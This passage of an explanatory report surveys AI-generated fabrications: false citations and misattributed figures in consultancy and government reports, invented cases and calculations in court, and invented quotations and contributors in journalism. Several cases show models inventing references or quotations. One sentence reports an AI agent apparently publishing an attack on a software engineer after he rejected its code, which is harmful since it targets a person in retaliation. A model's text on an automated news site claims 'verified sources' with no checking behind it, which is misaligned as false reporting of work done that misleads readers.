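Two other figures in the report seem to be real figures that were copied incorrectly. EY wrote that 72% of loyalty programmes had reported theft or fraud, and credited the figure to one company on page 6 and another on page 11. GPTZero traced it to a 2017 survey by the polling firm Ipsos, which seems to be the original source. On its web page *Reinforce loyalty program safeguards*, EY gave the 72% as a share of merchants instead. The other figure was an 89% rise in loyalty fraud, which EY dated "since 2019" in one place and from 2018 to 2019 in another. A real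 industry index partly supports the second version.

GPTZero published its findings on EY Canada's report on 14 May 2026 and judged 16 of the 27 references to be invented, according to Consulting.ca's *EY Canada takes down study after apparent AI hallucinations*. The same article gives the value of the unused points as US$200 million, which is a thousand times too small. EY Canada withdrew the report and said it was "reviewing the circumstances" of its publication, according to Information Age's *EY retracts cyber report littered with AI errors*. By then, more than 60 Australian newspapers had run an article that referred to the report.

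### KPMG's customers and PwC's charging points

KPMG's *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*, published in October 2025, describes how companies around the world use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. GPTZero examined its 45 citations and found that only five accurately pointed to real sources. Another 28 matched a real source but had a reworded title, a wrong author or some other false detail. The other 12 were too vague to identify.

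Several of the case studies were wrong about the companies they described. KPMG wrote that Verbund, an Austrian electricity company, was using AI agents to analyse energy use in real time. The nearest source reports that Verbund's investment arm put money into a Swedish start-up, and it does not mention agents. For claims about AI agents at the East Japan Railway Company, KPMG cited a press release from 2019, years before such products were on sale. KPMG also described Sara, an assistant at the airline Emirates, as a mobile chatbot that can change a passenger's flights, but Sara is a robot that cannot change bookings.

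Transport for London, Swiss Federal Railways, the bank UBS and Britain's National Health Service told the *Financial Times* that KPMG had wrongly described their use of AI in a report. Constantin (2026), in *KPMG pulled its AI report*, reported that the firm had removed the document and was investigating. The organisations know which systems they run, so their replies are stronger evidence than a failed search for a source.

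GPTZero also judged whether the closest real source supported each claim, for the 33 citations where it could identify one. Its two sets of verdicts can be combined:

| GPTZero's verdict on the citation | Source supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Unsure (12) | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Hallucinated (16) | 6 | 4 | 6 |

Six of the 16 "hallucinated" citations led to a source that supported the claim, while only one of the five accurate citations led to a source that fully supported it. The numbers are small, and GPTZero sometimes had to guess which source KPMG meant. Still, the results suggest that checking a report's references is different from checking its facts.

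KPMG wrote in the report that 55% of chief executives rank AI as their top investment priority, and credited this to "KPMG research". In its survey of chief executives published the same month, the firm reported 71%, up from 64% the previous year. The difference remains unexplained, though GPTZero allows that there may be an innocent reason, such as a different survey. The 55% figure spread through coverage of the report in trade publications and a major Czech newspaper.

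PwC's reports had fewer invented references but clearer errors in the numbers. GPTZero studied four reports that PwC Middle East published between 2024 and 2026, and found only four citations that met its definition of an AI-generated fake. In one of the reports, PwC cited the International Energy Agency for a claim that China had 13 million public charging points for electric vehicles. The agency's figure for 2024 was 3.58 million. PwC also gave a statistic about 60% of American electric-vehicle owners that neither of its two cited sources contains, and a figure of 73% from a survey of chief executives that the cited article does not mention. A program that only checks whether a source exists would miss these misattributed figures.

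GPTZero suggests that the 13 million came from the agency's count of electric cars sold in China, which a model had wrongly presented as a count of charging points. But GPTZero found that count in the agency's 2026 data, and PwC had cited the 2025 edition. Two large round numbers can also match by chance, so the explanation is only a guess.

In *Transforming Governance*, PwC stated that public bodies in Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia were using "Citizen Pulse", its system for analysing feedback from citizens. GPTZero found no support for this in the sources cited, and little sign that the system exists outside the report. PwC Australia had run surveys under the same name between 2018 and 2023, so a model may have merged two different things. PwC Middle East said it was "updating a limited number of supporting citations", according to The Decoder's *PwC has allegedly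 published AI-generated reports containing false or fabricated sources*. The *Financial Times* had verified GPTZero's research, according to International Accounting Bulletin's *PwC AI reports tainted by hallucination errors*.

### Other government reports

*Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) counts five cases in which AI errors embarrassed governments, including South Africa's. South Africa's draft AI policy of April 2026 listed 67 sources, at least six of them false. The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador published an education plan in August 2025 with at least 15 false sources, including a film that a university's style guide had made up as a sample reference. According to *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025), Deloitte's report on the shortage of doctors and nurses in a Canadian province attributed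 several fake studies to real researchers.

Deloitte's report for the Australian government, on a computer system that penalises welfare recipients, is unusual because the firm disclosed that it had used AI. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the version published in July 2025 cited nonexistent works. That version also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which named an OpenAI model among its tools, and refunded part of its fee.

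### Inferring that a model wrote it

Most publishers neither confirmed nor denied using AI, so investigators had to infer it. The table compares the cases that have enough detail available. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) gives the date for KPMG's report and lists the tool and the extent of AI use as unconfirmed.

| Document | Who found the errors | Time in public before exposure | AI use |
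|---|---|---|---|
| MAHA report | NOTUS | One week | Inferred |
| HHS grant notices | A lawyer suing HHS | Under three months | Inferred |
| EY Canada's loyalty report | GPTZero | About half a year | Inferred |
| KPMG's report on AI agents | GPTZero | Seven and a half months | Inferred |
| PwC Middle East's four reports | GPTZero | Over a year and a half for one of them | Inferred |
| Deloitte's report for Australia | A university researcher | Weeks | Admitted |

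The strongest evidence of chatbot use is leftover text from the tool. One web address in a PwC report ended with "utm_source=chatgpt.com", a tag that websites use to track where visitors came from. Both this tag and the text "oaicite" in the MAHA report make it very likely that somebody copied links from ChatGPT. But a person can find a link with a chatbot and still write the sentence and its number themselves.

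Investigators also look for errors that people seldom make. A researcher may misspell an author's name or give the wrong page, but is unlikely to cite a nonexistent article with a plausible title, a real journal and a working specialist as its author. In KPMG's list, 40 of the 45 titles were wrong, mostly because they paraphrased the real ones. GPTZero argues that a person would not do this so consistently. This argument is persuasive for a long list but much weaker for a single reference.

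In August 2023 KPMG delivered a study of research integrity to an Australian government agency. Marcus and Oransky, who run the news site *Retraction Watch*, found that it credited them with a book chapter they had never written. The other references they checked, about 20, all existed. Readers of the site suspected ChatGPT, but KPMG stopped replying to questions, and nobody has established where the false reference came from.

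Detection software provides weaker evidence than its exact scores suggest. GPTZero's detector gave an 84% chance that *Transforming Governance* was entirely AI-generated, and the figure rose to 100% without the reference list and other end matter. Even a correct score would not show where a claim came from, because a publisher might have used AI to polish sentences that people had researched properly. GPTZero also reports that false citations, false claims and high AI scores tended to occur together in the PwC reports. But it looked at only four reports, all of which its software had already flagged, and a sample that excludes reports with clean references cannot establish such a pattern.

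GPTZero has a commercial interest in these findings, and its articles end by inviting readers to try its product. It also defines hallucinated citations broadly, counting even a real source with a reworded title. Its tool flags anything it cannot verify online. GPTZero admits that this leads to false alarms, although its staff check the results by hand. Its individual findings are still easy to test. For example, anyone can open the International Energy Agency's report and look up the number of charging points.

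### What the cases can establish

These cases show that false references, and numbers attached to them, can pass through the checks of a government department or a large consultancy. Some of the errors could have been caught without special tools. EY's report named two partners and a senior manager as its authors, and any of them could have noticed that $200 billion had two meanings by comparing page 10 with the summary. Before publishing, KPMG could have asked UBS or Transport for London whether its descriptions were right.

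These cases can't be used to estimate how often such reports contain false citations. GPTZero searches automatically for consultancy reports with suspicious citations and writes about those it finds. Estimating a rate would require knowing how many reports it scanned and having a fair sample of all those published. The share of false citations in each document also doesn't show which publisher was most careless, because NOTUS and GPTZero counted different things. NOTUS counted sources that did not exist and found seven, about 1% of the MAHA report's footnotes. GPTZero counted 16, or 36% of KPMG's citations, but most of these were distorted versions of real sources.

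Documents with reference lists are also much more likely to be caught. All 45 of KPMG's citations were in one section of its report, and the claim about Emirates was elsewhere. Software of this kind has nothing to look up when a ministry or firm prints an invented percentage without a footnote. Invented numbers therefore probably come with invented references less often than known cases suggest, and those cases cannot show how many appear without a reference.

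Exposing invented material seldom changed a report's conclusions. HHS's spokesperson said that "the substance of the MAHA report remains the same". The department also continued to defend its concern about asthma prescriptions in a statement to the news outlet Stateline, carried by The Lund Report, a health news site. Deloitte kept its recommendations to the Australian government. EY and KPMG withdrew their reports, so there are no corrected conclusions to compare. A court did stop the teen pregnancy policy, at least for a time, but it had several other reasons for doing so.

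Authors can keep a conclusion after removing a false reference because other evidence supports it. There is real research on the overuse of oral corticosteroids, for example. They can also keep it because they had settled on it before they looked for evidence. In the corrected MAHA report, the commission kept its claim about asthma drugs but no longer estimated how common the problem was, which fits either explanation.

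## Invented authorities and unreliable calculations in court

Lawyers can question a witness under oath about where a number came from, which nobody could do with the consultancies and government departments behind the reports above. In a New York trust dispute in 2024, such questioning revealed that an expert had checked his damages calculation with a chatbot and could not explain how the chatbot reached its answer.

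### A damages calculation checked with Copilot

Owen Weber objected to the way his aunt, Susan Weber, had managed a trust for his benefit. The trust held a house on Cat Island in the Bahamas until January 2022, when the house sold for $485,000. Owen's expert, Charles Ranson, argued that Susan should have sold it in 2004 and invested the money. He took a hypothetical $250,000 and estimated what it would have been worth in the Vanguard Balanced Index Fund. He used Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot, to cross-check his calculations.

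In *Matter of Weber*, Judge Schopf (2024) wrote that Ranson could not recall what he had typed into Copilot, name the sources it had used or explain how it arrives at an answer. Nobody testified about whether Copilot's calculations allowed for fund fees or taxes.

Schopf then tried Copilot himself, asking it on a court computer what $250,000 invested in the fund on 31 December 2004 would be worth on 31 January 2021. Copilot gave $949,070.97, which differed from Ranson's figure. On two other court computers, it answered the same question with $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. Schopf acknowledged that the differences were small but wrote that "the fact there are variations at all" cast doubt on using Copilot to generate evidence.

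The highest and lowest totals differ by about 0.3%. Since each total is just the initial $250,000 multiplied by the fund's growth, Copilot probably used a slightly different growth figure each time. At least two of the three totals must be wrong, even though Copilot gave two of them to the cent. The test could not show whether any of them was right, and even three identical totals would have been weak evidence of accuracy. Anyone could have made a better check by comparing the growth that all three totals imply, 8.6–8.7% a year, with the fund's published returns.

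Schopf also asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for court. It replied that experts should verify them first, and he took this as a sign that its developers recognise the need for supervision. But that reply is also generated text and is no better as evidence than the totals.

Schopf held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before introducing it, and that the court should first hold a Frye hearing. In New York, these hearings test whether experts in the field generally accept a method. Ranson had insisted that his profession accepts using Copilot for expert reports, but he could not name a publication to support this. Schopf thought his ruling might be the first on the question in the state's Surrogate's Courts, which deal with wills and trusts.

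Schopf had already found that Weber had not proved any breach of duty, and he had rejected Ranson's damages figures for other reasons, so Copilot did not decide the case. Ranson had calculated damages from 2004, but the trust did not own the house until 2008. He had also ignored the actual sale for $485,000 and assumed $20,000 in closing costs when the real costs were $38,070. More accurate arithmetic would not have corrected these mistakes, which mattered far more than a difference of 0.3%.

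### Expert evidence with invented references

In *Kohls v. Ellison*, two plaintiffs challenged a Minnesota law against using deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) to influence elections. The state's attorney general defended the law with a sworn declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor and expert on AI and misinformation. The declaration cited two academic articles that do not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third.

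Hancock had written bullet points and asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to turn them into paragraphs. The law firm Dechert (2024) explains that he had typed "[cite]" as a reminder to add references later. The model replaced the reminders with invented references, and he did not notice. One of the reminders was for an article he had written himself, according to Law360's *4 Do's And Don'ts For Trial Lawyers Using Generative AI* (2025).

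Judge Laura Provinzino of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota excluded Hancock's declaration in January 2025 and declined to consider a corrected version. In her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs' Motion to Exclude*, she accepted that he had made an honest mistake and that his claims might still be accurate. But he had signed the declaration under penalty of perjury, and she wrote that citing fake sources "shatters his credibility with this Court". Hancock normally used software to check the references in his academic articles, but he had not done so for the declaration.

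In 2026, a federal court in Washington State found that invented citations made an expert's opinion inherently unreliable. According to NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026), the plaintiff's lawyer admitted that she had helped prepare expert reports and that two AI tools had generated the false citations. The experts had apparently not checked them.

### A real article with a false title

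In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers sued Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. By 2025 the two sides were arguing over how many of Claude's prompts and outputs Anthropic had to hand over. Olivia Chen, an Anthropic data scientist, proposed a sample with a relative margin of error of 25%. If 1% of the records were relevant, the sample's estimate would typically fall between 0.75% and 1.25%.

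One of Chen's footnotes cited a nonexistent article, "A Statistician's Guide to Making Sound Inferences from Noisy Data", which it attributed to Julien Dutant and Julia Staffel in *The American Statistician*. The link in the footnote led to a real article about margins of error for rare events, by Owen McGrath and Kevin Burke. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s attorney from Latham* (2025) reproduces the citation.

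Dukanovic (2025), one of Anthropic's lawyers, explained the error under oath in *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365*. She stated that a colleague had found the real article with a Google search, and that she had then given Claude the link and asked for a properly formatted citation. Claude returned the correct journal, year and link, but a false title and false authors. Her colleagues clicked the link, confirmed that the article supported Chen's point and corrected the volume and page numbers, but did not notice the false title and authors.

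Claude may have got the journal and year right because the link contains the journal's serial number and the year 2024. The link does not include the title or authors, so if Claude did not open the page, it could have made those up. Dukanovic did not say whether Claude had opened the page. Claude also changed the title of another source from "Computing Necessary Sample Size" to "Sample Size Estimation", much as the titles in KPMG's report were paraphrases of real ones.

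The publishers also questioned the number. McGrath and Burke recommend a relative margin of error between 10% and 50%, and Concord Music (2025) objected that this is not the 25% Chen proposed. Dukanovic replied that 25% is consistent with the range. It is, but the range is very wide. For 95% confidence, the standard formula for the number of records needed is

n ≈ 1.96² × (1 − p) / (p × ε²)

where p is the true share of relevant records and ε is the relative margin of error. If p is 1%, a 10% margin requires about 38,000 records, a 25% margin about 6,100, and a 50% margin about 1,500. The article would have supported any of these samples. Chen's choice of 25% rested on her own expertise, so even a correct footnote would not have shown where that exact number came from.

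Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen struck part of Chen's declaration. She wrote that the false citation "undermines the overall credibility" of the document, according to the website ChatGPT Is Eating the World.

### How many court cases are known

The best-known early case is *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline in New York. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the court and the airline's lawyers challenged the citations, the claimant's lawyers filed supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake decision.

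Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, began collecting such cases in April 2025. His database held 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

A decision in Charlotin's database must discuss the use of AI more than in passing, and the court must have found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's allegation is not enough, though Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions where nobody confirmed that AI was used. He sorts the errors into fabricated material, false quotations, misrepresented sources and outdated advice, and records whether each one concerns case law, a legal rule, or an exhibit or submission.

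Nearly all the entries in Charlotin's list concern legal citations. Of 50 entries from 9 to 23 January 2026, 47 involved at least one invented case, and only two involved errors in exhibits or submissions. None of the 50 is labelled as involving an invented number.

Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database in October and counted 1,492 entries from the United States. People without lawyers were responsible for 885 of them (59%), and 587 (39%) involved a lawyer. The database does not identify the AI tool in about four fifths of the lawyers' entries.

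The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate collection of United Kingdom cases, which reached 100 entries in October 2026. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally attributes 64% of them to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. He warns that these shares do not show which group makes more errors, since that would require knowing how many documents each group files.

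Charlotin's database grew quickly. The first two totals below come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), and the others from Charlotin, Vaquill AI and Robert.

| Date | Cases in the database |
|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

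In February 2026, a US appeals court cited the database and wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating" (Fifth Circuit, 2026). The quarterly counts have since fallen. According to Robert, there were 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools.

The decline is probably real, but these counts may exaggerate it. Between 10 October and 23 November the database gained 150 cases, more than the 117 counted for the whole quarter up to then, so some of the additions were evidently older cases. More cases from the latest quarters will probably be added later. But the database's growth has also slowed, from about five new cases a day between December and October to between three and four a day since.

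### Invented cases in judges' own orders

Judges have also issued orders that cite invented cases. *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) found that the database attributed eight American entries to judges, four from 2025 and four from 2026 up to late July.

A judge can cite invented cases without using AI. In one California case, a lawyer introduced nonexistent cases, opposing counsel did not notice, and the trial court cited them in its order. An appeals court upheld the order anyway, according to Reason's *AI in Court*. This citation laundering is more serious than usual because a court order binds the parties and later readers have good reason to trust its citations.

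Legal publishers can pass on invented cases too. In January 2026 a federal judge in California declined to punish a lawyer who had cited a nonexistent Wisconsin case. Charlotin records that the judge blamed the lawyer's reliance on Bloomberg's legal information service, which had reported the case.

### Why a false number is harder to catch than a false case

Courts are unusually good at catching invented cases because the opposing side benefits from exposing them. The plaintiffs' lawyers challenged Hancock's references, and the publishers' lawyers challenged Chen's. Case law is also public and indexed. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for checking citations against court records.

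Penalties give lawyers another reason to check. Of the 524 American entries from 2025, Langham counted 97 with a financial penalty and 59 with a referral to a disciplinary body. Judges also explain their decisions in public, which makes a database like Charlotin's possible.

Opposing lawyers still miss invented cases. ABA Journal reports that in one appeal, the winning side's lawyers seem to have learned of the other side's fabricated citations only when the court raised them. A Minneapolis court called it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked an opponent's citations, and said the court "should not be left as the last line of defense". A federal judge in a busy Texas division wrote that there were "scant resources to spare" for finding false citations, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*.

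Like a misattributed figure, a real case cited for something it does not say is harder to catch than an invented one. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* warns that a quick skim may not reveal the problem, since the case may concern a related area of law. Such errors may be replacing invented cases. Calvert's *A Ceaseless Struggle* (2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit's observation that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or false statements of law. Specialist research tools reduce the risk but do not remove it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal tools that use retrieval hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

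A false number in an affidavit, a written statement made under oath, can be even harder to catch, because the records needed to check it are often private. In *Weber*, Ranson, who charged $770 an hour, testified that the industry's standard analysis would have required reviewing about 216 investment statements, and that he had not done it because it cost too much. An opponent would have had to do much the same work to check his total properly.

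Opposing experts routinely produce different totals because they choose different dates, rates and assumptions. A lawyer may therefore attribute an unexpected figure to a difference of opinion, which could not explain a citation to an invented case.

The use of Copilot in *Weber* came out only through testimony. Most lawsuits settle before trial, so nobody cross-examines their experts in front of a judge. Even in *Concord*, where the argument was about a number, the investigation began because of the false article title.

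### What the database leaves out

The database omits invented cases that nobody noticed and those that lawyers corrected before a judge ruled on them. Dukanovic wrote that Anthropic's lawyers would have corrected Chen's footnote if the publishers had raised it with them first. In that case, there might have been no ruling for the database to record.

After invented cases appeared in a Georgia court's divorce ruling, Peter Henderson, who studies AI and law at Princeton, told Ars Technica that a few invented citations probably go overlooked (*It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*). He said opponents usually find the fakes, so the risk is presumably greatest where the other side has no lawyer or does not contest the case.

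The database also over-represents some countries. Robert reports that it covers the United States particularly well because court information is easier to obtain there, so the large American share of cases does not show that American lawyers are more careless.

Nobody can calculate an error rate from Charlotin's database, because nobody knows how many court documents people write with AI, though the number is probably large. Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of the civil lawsuits filed in 2026 in two California counties, excluding debt collection, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026). Charlotin told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". That is plausible for invented court decisions, given how many people now draft with AI and how easily an opponent can look up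 a citation. The database offers almost no evidence either way about invented numbers.

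## Invented material in journalism

News outlets publish corrections, so some should record percentages that a model invented and a reporter printed, but such corrections are rare. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of AI mistakes and scandals in the trade magazine *Press Gazette*, had 33 entries by mid-October 2026, and none was mainly about an invented statistic. About a dozen concern writers or experts who do not exist or who were using someone else's name. The rest include invented quotations, nonexistent books, altered photographs and columnists who broke an editor's rules on AI.

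Invented material reaches news pages in three ways. A journalist may print what a model wrote, an outside contributor or supplier may submit it, or a site may publish it automatically with no reporter involved.

### The nearest cases to an invented statistic

In November 2022 the technology site CNET began testing an in-house AI engine that drafted short explainers about personal finance. Editors prepared the outlines and edited the drafts, and CNET published 77 of them. After a complaint about errors in one article, CNET checked them all and corrected 41, or 53%. According to Tobitt, the editor-in-chief said that a "small number" needed substantial correction and that several had minor faults, such as incomplete company names and "transposed numbers". Editors therefore missed faults in more than half of the articles, but transposing a number is a copying mistake, and the audit does not show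 that the engine made figures up.

In May 2025 the Danish newspaper *Politiken* printed a fact box containing false claims about an author's prizes and books. *Politiken* has a tool that builds fact boxes from its own archive, but the paper's editor-in-chief said someone had used an open AI tool instead and nobody had checked the result. A similar box about a country or a disease would probably have contained statistics.

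Trade publications and a Czech newspaper repeated KPMG's figure of 55% of chief executives, which is the best-documented doubtful figure to reach the news. Nobody has shown that a model invented the figure. In another case, an Indian business publication cited false figures that someone had planted online.

Tobitt's list cannot show that invented statistics are rare in the news, because she collects the main cases and a wrong percentage seldom causes a scandal. Routine corrections also tend to give the right number without explaining where the wrong one came from.

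### Summaries printed as quotations

Reporters have printed invented quotations more often than invented figures, usually after asking an AI tool to extract or summarise text. In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica ran a story about Scott Shambaugh, a software engineer. An AI agent had apparently published an attack on him after he rejected its code. The reporter, Benj Edwards, tried to extract exact quotations from Shambaugh's blog post with an experimental AI tool. The tool refused to process the post, which described harassment, so Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. He ended up with a paraphrase in his notes and published it as Shambaugh's words without checking the post.

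Ars Technica published the article on 13 February and replaced it with an apology two days later, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*. Edwards had been Ars Technica's senior AI reporter.

*The New York Times* took more than two weeks to correct a similar mistake. In April 2026 it quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservatives, as demanding that "turncoats" in parliament resign and fight by-elections. An AI tool had summarised his views and presented the summary as a quotation. Poilievre had not used the word "turncoats", and the tool had also changed his policy. In the speech that the newspaper now quotes, he proposed letting voters petition to remove a member who switches parties.

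A journalist at the Danish newspaper *Berlingske* used an AI tool to summarise experts' quotations from an earlier article. The tool did not receive the article and made up material anyway. In May 2026 *Berlingske* removed seven paragraphs, corrected two quotations and suspended the journalist. A tool asked to summarise a survey that nobody attached could invent a percentage in the same way. A reporter who believed the survey was attached would have little reason to doubt the number.

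Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor of the Dutch newspaper *NRC* and chief executive of the publisher Mediahuis Ireland, wrote a newsletter about journalism. In March 2026, *NRC* reported that 15 of its 53 posts contained quotations the paper could not verify. Vandermeersch had summarised reports with ChatGPT, Perplexity and Gemini and trusted the summaries. He admitted that he had noticed false quotations in two posts late in 2025 and had not corrected them.

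### Why a false quotation is easier to expose

People can deny quotations they never gave, and their denials are strong evidence. Futurism reported that the Ars Technica quotations were exposed after Shambaugh said he had never spoken those words. The article also linked to his blog post, and Aftermath reported that readers noticed the quotations were not there.

Authors can recognise false descriptions of their own work too. In January 2025 the Dutch novelist Thomas Heerma van Voss read an article in the Dutch edition of *Harper's Bazaar* that got the plot of his book wrong. He asked ChatGPT what the book was about, and it gave a similar description. The publisher later admitted that AI had written the article.

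Usually, nobody can tell from personal experience that an invented percentage is false. If a newspaper prints the made-up claim that railway stations account for 34% of bicycle thefts, readers may find the figure high or low, but even station managers and cyclists cannot rule it out. A figure credited to a named polling firm is easier to expose because the firm can check its records. If the figure is credited only to "a recent survey", there is no named firm to check it.

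Still, people do not reliably catch false quotations of themselves. They may never see the article. Vandermeersch's false quotations came to light only after a reporter investigated. When articles by a freelance writer called Victoria Goldiee came under suspicion in 2025, several people she had quoted denied ever speaking to her, but only after an editor in Toronto contacted them.

A denial can also come too late to stop an invented quotation from spreading. What's New in Publishing's *The Risk of AI* describes an AI-assisted story in *The Economic Times*, an Indian newspaper, that attributed an invented quotation to the disinformation researcher Nina Jankowicz. Search engines indexed the story, and others copied it.

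### Contributors and suppliers

In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* published a summer reading list that included books that do not exist. A freelance writer, Marco Buscaglia, had used AI to prepare it for King Features, a company that sells ready-made pages to newspapers. King Features said he had not disclosed his use of AI. The *Sun-Times* printed the supplement containing the list "without review from our editorial team" and did not tell readers that another company had produced it. Each organisation had relied on the one before it, much like the officials and co-authors who let false references into government reports.

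Readers are less likely to catch an invented percentage in a supplement than an invented book, because anyone who wants the book will soon find that it does not exist, while few would search for the source of the percentage.

Other contributors gave editors false identities, and payment details exposed some of them. In 2025 *Wired* withdrew an article by "Margaux Blanchard" after an unusual request for payment, and later called the story "an AI fabrication". The *Mississippi Free Press* became suspicious of a columnist in 2026 when the name on an invoice did not match. Its opinion editor said the column itself had not seemed unusual.

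In September 2026, *Science* magazine removed an article after learning that its author had impersonated Caroline Williams, a British science journalist. The editors had found no specific mistakes in it, though two of the quotations had already appeared in other writers' stories. An editor who withdraws an article because of its author does not need to establish which of its figures were false, which may partly explain why invented statistics are missing from Tobitt's list.

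Being published in one outlet can also help a fake contributor get published in another. More than two dozen articles by "Daniel Robson", apparently an AI-generated persona, appeared in Canadian outlets. The magazine *Policy Options* accepted one partly because other outlets had already published him. Its editor-in-chief, Les Perreaux, called this "a form of trust cascade in which publication itself becomes a credential". The writer gains credibility much as a number does through citation laundering.

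Invented or doubtful experts usually reach the press through services that connect journalists with people to quote. "Dr Eleni Nicolaou", supposedly an art therapist from Cyprus, appeared more than 30 times in outlets including *Forbes* and *Vice* before one such service removed her profile in September 2026. Her only visible affiliation was with a website that sells paint-by-numbers kits. Tobitt reports that companies appear to use such experts to get links from news sites and so rank higher in Google searches. A quick response containing a statistic would suit a busy reporter, but nobody has counted how many responses contain one.

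### Sites with no reporter

In June 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, reported that a site called News-USA Today had quoted five invented EFF experts in two months. After EFF tried to reach the site's listed contacts, the site published another story quoting an invented executive director. EFF did not establish that a model had written the articles, and it objected to the invented people "whether or not they're using AI".

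EFF had complained in September 2025 about false quotations from its real staff. WebProNews had published a quotation from Eva Galperin that she had not given to anyone. It later attributed an invented statement to her colleague Corynne McSherry, citing an article in *The Verge* that EFF could not find and that was apparently invented too. The site did not answer EFF's enquiry about the Galperin quotation, and the article containing it later disappeared from the site.

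Futurism found signs of automation at Brown Brothers Media, which runs sites such as *Space Daily* and admitted using invented contributors until May 2026. One *Space Daily* article from April began "Now I have all the verified sources I need", followed by a model's plan to include four or five links to "real, verified" web addresses. The model generated this text, so it is not evidence that anyone had checked the sources.

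Established magazine brands have also published articles under invented names. The Belgian edition of *Marie Claire* credited just under half of its articles in the first part of 2025 to one invented writer. An executive at its publisher said the articles were part of a test and had received no editorial review, but they now carry notices saying that the editorial team reviewed and edited them.

Automated sites may well be the largest source of invented statistics in anything resembling news. Nobody can tell from corrections whether they are, because these sites may delete an article without notice or leave it up.

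### What AI assistants tell people about the news

Public broadcasters have measured how well AI assistants answer questions about the news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of such broadcasters, and the BBC published the results in October 2025 as *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 shared questions to the free versions of four assistants, in 14 languages, during May and June 2025. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible.

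Journalists from the broadcasters rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, whether each answer separated opinion from fact, and whether it added opinions. For each criterion, they could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". The last row of the table is calculated from the others.

| Assistant | Answers with any significant issue | Answers with a significant sourcing issue |
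|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |
| All except Gemini | 34% | 18% |

Sourcing issues included giving no source and citing one that did not support the claim. Gemini's failures account for much of the widely quoted 45%. Each of the four assistants had significant accuracy issues in 18–22% of its answers. Outdated information was one of the most common faults. Three assistants named Francis as the current pope weeks after his death.

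The study is relevant to reporters who use the same tools, but none of these answers appeared in a newspaper, so 45% is not an error rate for journalism. Of 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant errors in those quotations. When asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity apparently invented two quotations and reworded a third, changing "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000" to "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000".

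The EBU has no comparable result for numbers, which its reviewers assessed together with names, dates and other facts, but two of its questions give a hint. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had significant issues, compared with 47% of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake. The death toll had risen repeatedly as news came in, so many of the wrong figures may have been real but out of date.

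The assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, a total that includes extra questions chosen by individual broadcasters. That fits the argument by Kalai and colleagues that developers reward guessing over declining to answer, though most of these questions had answers.

The broadcasters had an interest in the result, since they compete with AI assistants for audiences and used the study to call for regulation. They also asked the assistants to use their reporting, which may have caused some of the sourcing faults by leading assistants to cite irrelevant pages from the right broadcaster. ChatGPT, for example, cited the Wikipedia page about Finland's broadcaster Yle for a claim about the pope.

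The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. In the BBC's own samples, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37% in about six months. The share with accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance in samples of 362 and 237 answers. The comparison is also rough because the BBC had switched from paid to free versions of some assistants.

The EBU was still citing the October 2025 results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Developers have since replaced the models tested. The same article reports that 10% of respondents to an international survey use chatbots for news, up from 7% in the EBU's source a year earlier.

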